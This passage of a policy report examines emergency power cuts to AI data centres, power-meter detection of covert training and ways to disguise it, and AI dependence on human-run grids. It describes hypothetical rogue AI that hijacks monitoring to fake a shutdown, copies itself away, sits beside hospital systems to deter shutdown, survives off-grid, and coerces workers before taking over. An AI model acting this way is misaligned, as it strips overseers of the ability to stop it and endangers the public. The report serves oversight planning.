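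Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. For the Hugging Face breach, these questions would have been fairly easy to answer once OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI could have stopped the test or disconnected the test computers from the internet, then checked with Hugging Face that the intrusion had ended. There would have been no reason to involve a utility.

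These questions are harder to answer when the AI has taken over its developer's accounts and monitoring. Attempts to stop it through software may then appear to succeed while the system keeps running. A power cut is easier to verify, because an engineer at the open breaker can check with a voltmeter whether the equipment still has power.

### Who else would lose service

Many data centres house several companies' computers, so one failure can disrupt all of them. On 14 October 2023, the cooling failed at an Equinix data centre in Singapore used by both Citibank and DBS, the country's largest bank. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed.

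An accident in South Korea came closer to a deliberate power cut. In October 2022, batteries caught fire at a data centre near Seoul, and its operator cut power to the whole building so that firefighters could safely use water. The building held about 32,000 servers belonging to Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app. People lost messaging, payments and taxi bookings, and Kakao took more than five days to restore everything. Naver, a rival with computers in the same building, recovered most of its services much sooner because it had spread them across other sites. Such redundancy would protect bystanders in an emergency shutdown, but it would also help a rogue AI survive the shutdown.

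Emergency services may also depend on the building. When the FBI seized the computers at a Dallas hosting company in 2009, its chief executive said about 50 businesses had lost their email and data. He also said the raid was affecting emergency calls, because many of his clients were telephone companies. Hospitals have their own generators, but these can't power computers elsewhere that hold their records. In July 2022, a heatwave disabled both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large hospital group in London. Staff had to work on paper, and it took weeks to restore all the systems.

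The largest AI sites house computers for fewer other organisations. Shutting down Amazon's New Carlisle site would mainly affect users of Anthropic's models, though these could include hospitals and banks that have no computers there. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider rules for switching dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

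Fear of this damage makes people slower to act. Suppose that a real incident would cause *H* dollars of harm, that a power cut has a probability *q* of preventing it, and that the cut itself does *C* dollars of damage. Officials who weigh only expected costs should cut the power if the probability *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*qH*)

Take *H* as $100 billion, as in the earlier example, and *q* as one half:

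| What loses power | Assumed damage from the cut | How likely a real incident has to be |
|---|---|---|
| A few racks | $1 million | 0.002% |
| A shared building | $500 million | 1% |
| A whole region | $10 billion | 20% |

If *q* were only 5%, because the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere, the figure for the shared building would rise from 1% to 10%. Doubt that a cut would work therefore adds to the reluctance to cause damage. An AI could discourage a shutdown by running in the same building as a hospital's computers.

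Operators can reduce the damage in advance by putting AI computers on separate breakers from everything else. This would cost little in a new building and would let officials order a power cut on weaker evidence.

### Measures with worldwide reach

If copies of an AI were running in many countries, no single government could order all of them shut off. In RAND's November 2025 paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer examined three drastic alternatives and found none of them dependable.

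The first is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded high above the atmosphere. The pulse induces currents in power lines and electronics over a huge area. An explosion 400 kilometres up has a line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the planet would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the areas they reach would overlap. Some shielded computers would probably survive, but the damage to electricity, water and hospitals could kill people on a scale comparable to the disaster the pulse was meant to prevent.

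Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage than cutting the power, but no single authority could order it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange traffic by agreement. Their operators, including those in hostile countries, would all have to stop together, and the engineers coordinating the shutdown would lose their own communications. Copies of the AI would keep running on their local computers but could not reach each other, which might still give people more time to respond.

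The third option is to release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system or take over the computing resources it needs. This AI could spread as fast as its target and might do little damage if it worked. But people would have to build and test it beforehand, and be confident that it would beat a very capable opponent without getting out of control itself.

These weaknesses make early, local action more valuable. Officials who hesitate to cut power to one building because of the damage it would cause might later have to choose between measures that would harm billions of people.

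### Attack and abuse

Someone who wants to do harm could misuse a system that can switch off important computers. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers remotely, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. They also damaged the equipment operators needed to close the breakers remotely, so engineers had to go to substations and close them by hand.

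An attacker with remote control of the breakers at every large AI site could do something similar. The American grid coped when 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared in July 2026, but a sudden loss several times as large might cause blackouts elsewhere. Requiring someone to operate the switch by hand makes such an attack much harder, but it also slows a legitimate shutdown, particularly at an unstaffed site.

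Governments could also misuse power cuts to punish critics, as they could misuse conditions on grid connections. The federal government can already put strong pressure on AI companies without a kill switch. In June 2026, it directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models, an episode that Hendrix (2026) examines in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the president's executive order on AI rests on broad discretion and is meant to avoid accountability to the courts.

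The proposals differ most in when a judge becomes involved. The October bill requires a judge's approval first, which gives the strongest protection against abuse but could delay a shutdown by hours or days. Under California's plan, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would also need compelling evidence, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards.

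The AI Kill Switch Act also prioritizes speed. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The secretary would have to report every order to Congress and verify that the developer had carried it out. The developer would have to preserve the weights and operating records, which would help investigators judge whether the order was justified.

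However, the bill sets no expiry date for orders. An automatic time limit, like the 15 days for grid security orders or Britain's 30 days for emergency regulations, would fix this without slowing the initial response. The secretary could renew an order, but would have to justify it again. The bill also exempts the non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to spot abuse.

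### Threats between states

Governments might also cut off AI sites in other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival could start with spying and covert sabotage, then openly launch cyberattacks on a site's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper recommends building large AI sites away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

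An attack doesn't require a court order, but threatening one creates a serious risk of war, because each side has to guess how much progress the other will tolerate. A rival might see a data centre's construction from space and still not know what its owner was training there, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. Deterrence of this kind also depends on AI development needing large, vulnerable sites. If a state could train a dangerous model in many small buildings, its rivals would have trouble finding enough of them to make the threat believable.

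## What electricity meters can reveal about AI training

A data centre's electricity use can reveal things about the computers inside that satellite images can't show. Readings taken several times a second can suggest whether thousands of chips are training a model together. Readings over months can help authorities find large sites. If a country has agreed to switch a site off, a power reading close to zero is good evidence that it has done so.

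### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Power demand is high while the chips compute and falls while they wait, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and the chips' power use falls by about 30% during the wait. At a 10-megawatt site, where the computers use about 7.7 megawatts, that would be a dip of more than 2 megawatts about once a second.

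Researchers have measured this pattern, mostly on a small scale. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows regular drops in power across all eight servers training a language model with 70 billion weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that when Meta trained its much larger Llama 3.1 model, demand sometimes changed almost instantly by tens of megawatts. The swings vary widely in size. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

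The rhythm stands out at a large site because the chips change their power demand together. The total demand of 10,000 synchronized chips swings 10,000 times as much as that of one chip, whereas if the chips varied independently, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically fluctuate only about 100 times as much (the square root of 10,000).

Serving a model draws power much less regularly than training one. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the servers add and remove requests at every step. Their power draw can fluctuate a lot, but usually not at regular intervals.

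### Finding the rhythm with one meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether an inspector could detect training with a single meter on a site's power supply. In its scenario, an agreement bans large training runs, and the operator says the site is only serving models. The inspector owns the meter, so they don't have to trust the operator's staff or computers.

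They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated its power draw, using Ko and Zhu's model for the training. One main job, either training or serving, gets 90% of the computers' peak power. Eight smaller training jobs run in the background in both cases, so the method has to pick out the main job's rhythm. Each recording lasts five minutes.

The rhythm is hard to detect when it drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anywhere from seconds to hours. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

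Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar, which follows faint sounds whose pitch changes. It has three steps:

1. Divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculate how strongly the power fluctuates in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
2. Put the results on a map, with time along one side and frequency along the other, and make stronger fluctuations brighter. Training appears as a bright, wandering line, and serving as scattered speckles.
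3. Find the path across the map that collects the most brightness, after subtracting a penalty whenever the path moves to a different frequency.

The score for a recording is

(total brightness along the best path − total penalties) / 36

The penalty stops the path from jumping freely between random bright spots. There are 23³⁶, or about 10⁴⁹, possible paths, but the program avoids checking each one by keeping only the best path to each frequency as it moves from frame to frame. In one example, a recording of serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

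Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of serving recordings would cause a false alarm. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected every training run with drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second. At 1.5 cycles per second, the largest drift they tested, it still detected 96%.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations would need about 3.4 readings a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because a training cycle lasts about a second and its high and low parts cancel out. Billing meters are far too slow, since they typically record use at intervals of 15 minutes or longer.

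A single alarm is weak evidence of training if 1% of recordings from sites that only serve models cause one. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so such a site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings, with a threshold that would wrongly flag roughly one in 1,000 of these sites.

### When the operator tries to hide

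The same study tested eight general ways of disguising training, at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of recordings. Further tests produced a stronger disguise, which hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But large training runs last for weeks, and the operator has to avoid detection throughout.

| | Most effective disguise | Next most effective |
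|---|---|---|
| Runs caught within 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| Within 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| Within 24 hours | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computing needed to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

The inspector therefore catches at least 87% of disguised runs within a day. Watching longer might not catch many of the rest. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs that used the most effective disguise, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would probably never have caught them.

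The most effective disguise also adds less overhead, so the 93% figure matters more than the 267%. With further tuning, Kimpson and colleagues reduced that overhead to 81%. If the 93% applied to the earlier example of a 10²⁵-FLOP training run, the 10,000 chips would need about 56 days instead of 29, and 13.5 gigawatt-hours instead of 7. That could put a company well behind its competitors. But Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break an agreement might accept training that takes twice as long. The threat of detection may therefore discourage companies more than governments.

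### What the simulation leaves open

These detection rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu could not check it precisely against a whole data centre because operators keep such data private. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real-world data on these fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't just scale up measurements from one chip, because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others as chips do when they train together. The power draw of one A100, an older Nvidia chip, varied by only a few watts out of about 370 during training.

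The simulation of serving is weaker still, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving systems work and haven't compared it with real recordings. If real serving is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will cause more false alarms. For example, processing a large batch of documents overnight might produce a training-like cycle.

They also tested methods that combined several features of the power signal. The tests used five loads that resembled training but produced no model, including requests that arrived in regular waves and a controller that switched power up and down. Every method misclassified at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A more sensitive meter can't solve this completely, because two loads with identical power draws produce the same readings on any meter. An alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect a site, but it doesn't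 prove that anyone is training a model there.

A steady meter reading doesn't rule out training, because operators already smooth the swings in power that training causes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed these swings from a very large cluster's power draw. Where batteries do the smoothing, an inspector could still detect the swings by putting the meter between the batteries and the computers.

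The overhead of hiding training is uncertain because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with only 30 million weights, over 3,000 times smaller than the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the inspector would also need to know how large each run was. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that power readings alone put only weak limits on how much computing a site has done.

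### Measurements on real chips

Evidence from real hardware comes from sensors much closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a current sensor on one H200, a successor to the H100, to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families absent from the classifier's training data. They published 1,610 five-second recordings, including 680 in which they tried to disguise the work.

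Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Inspectors first record the chip doing the work the operator has declared, then treat anything that looks different as suspicious, so they don't need to predict what forbidden training will look like. They might have to see the operator's code during the first recording, but not during everyday monitoring.

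In 23.4 hours of recordings, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The method depends on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time. That failure is easy to notice. A corrupted recording can be worse, because the monitor may miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm sounds.

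A site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 of these sensors to cover every chip, while Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only one meter. Checking a random sample of chips might be enough to catch a training run that used most of the site's chips.

### Training spread across several sites

A developer can also train one model at several sites at once. The sites' power demand may then rise and fall together, which a utility could notice by comparing them. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, using the once-a-second readings that grid operators already collect. These readings are too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, but they can capture the shared changes that Chaudhary and colleagues look for, which last 10 to 30 seconds.

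Their index measures how much of the fluctuation at *N* substations follows a single pattern. In the simplest case, where every pair of substations has the same correlation ρ, it is

index = (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

For three substations, the index is 0.33 if their demand varies independently and 1 if it moves in perfect unison. A correlation of 0.7 between them gives an index of 0.8. The same calculation also identifies which substations are taking part.

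The method worked well on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. It was designed to protect the grid, and its index also rises for other shared causes, such as cooling systems that switch on together. To find training spread across regions, utilities in those regions would have to pool their readings. Still, the method could give inspectors a reason to look at sites that seem unremarkable on their own.

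### Finding sites by size

All these methods require somebody to know where to put the meter or which readings to compare. Finding an unknown site is a different task, and it gets much harder as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, measured in H100s or their equivalent:

| Chips | Power | Data centres worldwide above this power | Cooling equipment | What else uses power like this |
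|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Large cooling towers or chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Between 335 and 30,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hospitals, cold stores, large supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The counts for the largest and smallest sizes come from a 2023 estimate, which probably missed some company-owned data centres and some in China.

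Cooling equipment reveals a 10-megawatt site because it is unusually large for the building. Such a site fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 100-chip site, by contrast, fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

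The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection is weak. It comes from a single image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres smaller than 10 megawatts.

Heat imaging can also help identify data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly and its cooling keeps pace. An office building usually warms and cools with its working hours. But a cold store also runs day and night, so heat imaging is more useful for narrowing a list of candidates than for identifying a site on its own.

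Utility records have a similar weakness, because a search for customers whose demand is high and barely changes between day and night would also find smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Hourly records average out the one-second rhythm of training, so a meter that takes more frequent readings might help to distinguish an AI site from the others. A declaration of the site's purpose when it connected to the grid might also help. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records at all.

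Once inspectors know about a site, they can check whether its power draw matches the chips it has declared. Scher and Thiergart warn that this works poorly when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 megawatts today could need only 1 megawatt in about five years. For this reason, and because developers can divide training between sites, they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for hidden data centres.

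Chip records also limit how much computing can be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced so far may have no traceable owner. At a kilowatt each, these chips would draw about a gigawatt. That much power use would be hard to hide at one site, but it could be split among 100 sites drawing 10 megawatts each.

### Confirming that a site is switched off

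Power readings are more conclusive when an agreement requires a site to stop completely. The inspector then only needs to know whether the computers have enough electricity to do anything, not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe this as an option for emergencies or for a transition while governments set up better checks. They think countries could do this within a year, given the political will.

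Inspectors would measure the electricity the site draws from the grid and account for every generator and battery on the premises. Thermal images could provide a further check. None of this would require access to the operator's code or models.

The reading might not be zero, because an idle building may still need lights, alarms and some ventilation. The allowance for these has to be small. If an agreement let a 100-megawatt site keep drawing 1 megawatt, just 1% of its normal power, the site could still run about 1,000 H100s. They could serve 500 copies of the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, or carry out the 10²⁵-FLOP training run in just under ten months. Inspectors would therefore want to disconnect the computer halls entirely and meter the remaining equipment separately.

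If a building also houses other computers, Scher and Thiergart suggest unplugging only the AI chips, with cameras or visiting inspectors to confirm it. The operator could even take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table. If the AI computers had their own power circuit, a meter on it could show that they were off.

After a loss of control, the same readings could help investigators confirm that a system stays off while they examine it. But a building may draw no power because someone has moved its chips to another site, so inspectors would also have to count the chips and watch the exits.

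## Whether AI will go on depending on power systems run by people

Metering an AI site or cutting its power works only while people run the power system. Some people also find AI's dependence on them reassuring, because an AI that got rid of people would lose the workers who fuel and repair its electricity supply. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that for an AI, killing everyone would be suicide. That is true of today's systems, but how long it stays true depends on how soon robots can do the physical work and how much of the grid's work companies hand over to machines.

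### A year of upkeep

A gas turbine that runs continuously is due for its first inspection after about 11 months. TWI's *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines* gives the usual intervals as 8,000 operating hours for the combustor, 24,000 for the parts in the path of the hot gas, and about 48,000 for a major inspection. Rough use shortens these intervals, since one emergency stop from full load wears the machine as much as eight normal starts do. According to GlobalSpec's *Gas Turbine Operating and Maintenance Considerations*, people do this work on site, taking the turbine apart, inspecting it and putting it back together.

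A turbine that misses an inspection doesn't stop on the due date, however. Other kinds of neglect would stop it much sooner.

| Equipment | Work needed over a year | How soon it fails without people |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | Keeping gas flowing through the pipeline, restarting after faults, changing air filters, washing the compressor, inspecting the combustor | One to three days, when pipeline pressure drops, or at the first fault that nobody clears |
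| 1,000 large transformers | Testing the insulating oil, fixing leaks and cooling fans, replacing the five to ten that typically fail | Most would last for years, but the grid loses capacity with each failure |
| Solar farm | Cutting back plants, cleaning panels, replacing failed inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current | The panels last for decades, but most inverters shut down within seconds if the grid goes dead |

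The estimate for pipelines comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a reply to a reader by Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-station control rooms and consulted other specialists. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many would shut down within 12 to 18 hours if left unattended. A gas plant that also has a steam turbine might last a day or two, a nuclear plant a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam days or weeks.

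The grid would fail sooner than its sturdiest plants, because each failure puts more strain on what remains. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were working to save them. Una wrote when coal supplied half of American electricity. A grid with less coal and more batteries might last longer, though it would also rely more on gas pipelines.

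On-site generation doesn't remove this dependence. A data centre with its own gas turbines could keep running if the grid collapsed, but it would lose power when the pipeline stopped delivering gas.

Chips wear out more slowly but are much harder to replace. AI Impacts puts their working life at five to seven years and points out that much of the knowledge needed to make them exists only in engineers' heads.

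### Getting by on less

A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post objects that it overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. One is to use less power. A single copy of the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs about 2 kilowatts, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day. In a sunny place, about 25 ordinary solar panels could supply that, with a battery smaller than an electric car's to cover the night. The system would need no fuel and could run until the battery, inverter or chips failed. With spare parts and a robot or person to fit them, it might last for decades.

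An AI that survived this way would have lost nearly all of its computing power and could not make new chips. But it would depend on people only to run a gigawatt site, not for its survival, and the gap between these two kinds of dependence widens as AI becomes more efficient.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a much stricter standard in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build new power plants. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, sees less than a 10% chance of one within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

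### Robots that build robots

Researchers at Forethought expect machines to take over physical work in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold because workers would be about twice as productive, organisations would be about three times better run, and twice as many people would do manual jobs. In the second, robots do all physical work, including building more robots. In the third, very small machines copy themselves much faster, perhaps in days, as fruit flies can.

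So AI might depend on human hands more than ever before it stopped needing them.

Forethought tentatively estimates, using two methods, that the number of robots would at first double in around a year. The first method starts from American manufacturers, which own about $2.10 of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they add in a year. If all of that value went into more factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that time by half or more. The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back what it cost to build. The simplest version gives five months. Allowing for practical obstacles raises this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human mental work from the robot's price lowers it to about one year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to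 double.

These doubling times explain much of the difference between Cotra's and Lee's views. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Suppose they need 50 million, and one robot can replace one person. Manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number of robots would have to double nine times. That would take nine years at Forethought's rate and 54 years at the recent rate.

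Lee doubts that the fast doubling will start soon. A prototype robot may work for an hour or two before its battery runs out and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades. He also thinks companies will usually find it cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job with simple machines and hire a person for the rest, such as climbing a pole or being on site at a mine in Chile. Cotra replies that robots' main weakness is their brains, which are improving quickly, and that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate whatever slows chip production.

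### Energy as the tightest limit

Robots also need power, and building power plants takes energy. An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If the payback time is *T* and all of the output goes into building more of the same, the system grows at a rate of at most 1/*T*, so it takes at least 0.69*T* to double.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the economy could grow with 2017 production methods if robots and computers replaced all human labour, and estimated that output could double about once a year.

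His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* assumes that factories also run at emergency rates. Of the industries it compares, energy production takes the longest to produce enough to replace its own equipment and inputs.

| Energy supply | Slowest energy industry | Its payback time | Fastest doubling of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 7 months |
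| All electric, from solar farms | Electricity generation | 1.6 years | 17 months |
| Free energy (hypothetical) | None | None | 5.5 months |

With today's mix, energy is the tightest limit only by a small margin, since making it free would cut the doubling time by less than two months. Energy matters much more in the solar economy, but Binder thinks a better design could remove most of that limit. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Thin panels designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, might do so in about ten days. After accounting for factories and construction delays, he finds such a system could double in about 16 days.

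That is a physical limit, and it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. An AI that ran on panels that last only a year would also have to replace its entire power supply every year.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it commented that Binder's work shows fast post-AGI growth is possible, but shows very little about how likely it is. Growth is also much slower in his model of the transition from today's economy. In that model, even if AI that could do all human work arrived tomorrow, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, so people would have time to notice.

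Binder also considers what happens if machines can do all but one task in 20. He argues that growth would continue, because workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, and production could expand 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Throughout that expansion, the machines would still depend on people to do the remaining task.

### What machines do on the grid now

China has gone furthest in putting robots to work on the grid, mostly to inspect it. In one district of Guangzhou, humanoid and four-legged robots can identify faults with over 90% accuracy and replace more than 80% of repetitive manual inspection, according to the power company's own figures in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) describes a robot in Kunming that moves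 along the lines by itself and looks for hazards.

Some robots also do physical work on live lines. *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes two-armed robots that connect new 10,000-volt lines and trim nearby branches for nine power units in Heilongjiang province. Electricians on the ground steer them with a tablet. State Grid Ningdong Power (2026) first used a robot on live lines to install bird repellents. The robot's arms did the gripping and positioning, but staff lifted it into place with a bucket truck and controlled the operation remotely.

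Other machines are further from everyday use. In October, engineers finished and tested a robot that checks a string of 35 insulators on a 500,000-volt line in six minutes, according to Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*. Yicai reports that State Grid, the country's largest power company, planned to buy 8,500 robots in 2026 for about 6.8 billion yuan, including 5,000 robot dogs and 500 humanoids for live-line work. State Grid employs more than a million people, so the order amounts to less than one robot per hundred employees. According to Yicai, robots have yet to master live-line work, complicated repairs and the handling of sudden faults.

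Controlling a power grid is easier to automate than repairing it. For decades, ordinary software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) describes AI that forecasts demand and balances supply, and batteries that charge and discharge without human instruction, though regulation and safety rules still limit how far these systems can modify themselves. According to a World Economic Forum article (2026), AI can't do much more until grid equipment can sense and react within milliseconds. People still matter most when something unusual happens. In 2003, operators isolated a large part of western New York from the failing grid, which kept nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply running and later helped restart the rest.

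### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space could operate without a power grid, fuel pipelines or repair crews. In some orbits the Sun almost never sets, so solar panels can supply nearly constant power without fuel or large batteries.

Companies have proposed putting far more computing in orbit than they have launched so far. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

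Size is a serious obstacle. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply a gigawatt. All that power turns into heat, which the satellites have to radiate into space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A two-sided radiator at room temperature sheds roughly 800 watts per square metre, so the satellites would also need at least 1.2 square kilometres of radiator.

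The main difference for control is that nobody could cut the power to a satellite by hand. The operator could send a shutdown command by radio, but an AI that had taken over the satellite might ignore it. People could still refuse to relay the AI's signals, which would leave it running but cut off. Satellites in low orbits also often last only about five years, and replacing them requires chip factories, rockets and launch sites. Moving to orbit would therefore replace a daily dependence on power workers with an occasional dependence on people who build and launch satellites.

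### Who has leverage over whom

Needing people gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to obey them. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could wait, keeping people working until it no longer needed them. Cotra also thinks an AI could take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical jobs.

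Power workers would also find it hard to strike against an AI alone, because the same grid supplies everyone. Practical Engineering (2022) reports that most telecommunications sites have batteries for four to eight hours, although critical ones often have generators too. Many data centres have enough diesel to run for a day or more. If grid workers walked out, much of the public could lose phone service before the AI lost power. If they kept running the grid and refused only to repair it, the public would be spared at first, but the refusal could take months to have any effect.

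The crew at a site with its own power station is in a stronger position because it could stop the turbines without blacking out a city. Generating power on site gives the utility less leverage over an AI company and gives the plant's technicians more, at least until robots replace them.

Power systems may also come to depend more on AI, for ordinary commercial reasons. Energy Central's trade article *It's Not About Money* says the electricity industry has a growing workload and fewer people to handle it, and discusses whether AI can fill the gap. A utility that can't hire enough engineers could let software make more of its decisions for that reason alone. Gruetzemacher counts this kind of overdependence as a route to accidental loss of control, in which people lose the skills to manage without AI or can no longer agree to switch it off. After the 2015 attack, Ukraine's distributors sent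 engineers out to close breakers by hand, which a company that had let its engineers go couldn't do.

If AI ran the grid, cutting its power might also mean losing the system that kept the lights on.

### Signs that the dependence is weakening

AI Impacts argues that people would see signs before AI stopped depending on them. An AI that wanted to be sure it could survive alone would have to practise making chips and maintaining a grid, which is much easier to notice than a hidden intention. But the practice would warn people only if it looked unusual. If companies automate the same work to save money, the AI would get its practice openly without giving anyone reason for alarm.

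It would therefore help to measure the dependence directly. Cotra wants somebody to map every step of AI production and track how many people it still needs. She thinks the fall from millions to thousands matters a great deal, because an AI might be able to bribe or coerce a group that small. She and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and how well they work, and Lee pays particular attention to cost and ease of repair. For the power system, some more specific changes would be informative:

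| What to watch | Late 2026 | What would show that AI needs people less |
|---|---|---|
| Live-line work | Robots do selected jobs under human control | Robots find and repair storm damage with nobody steering them |
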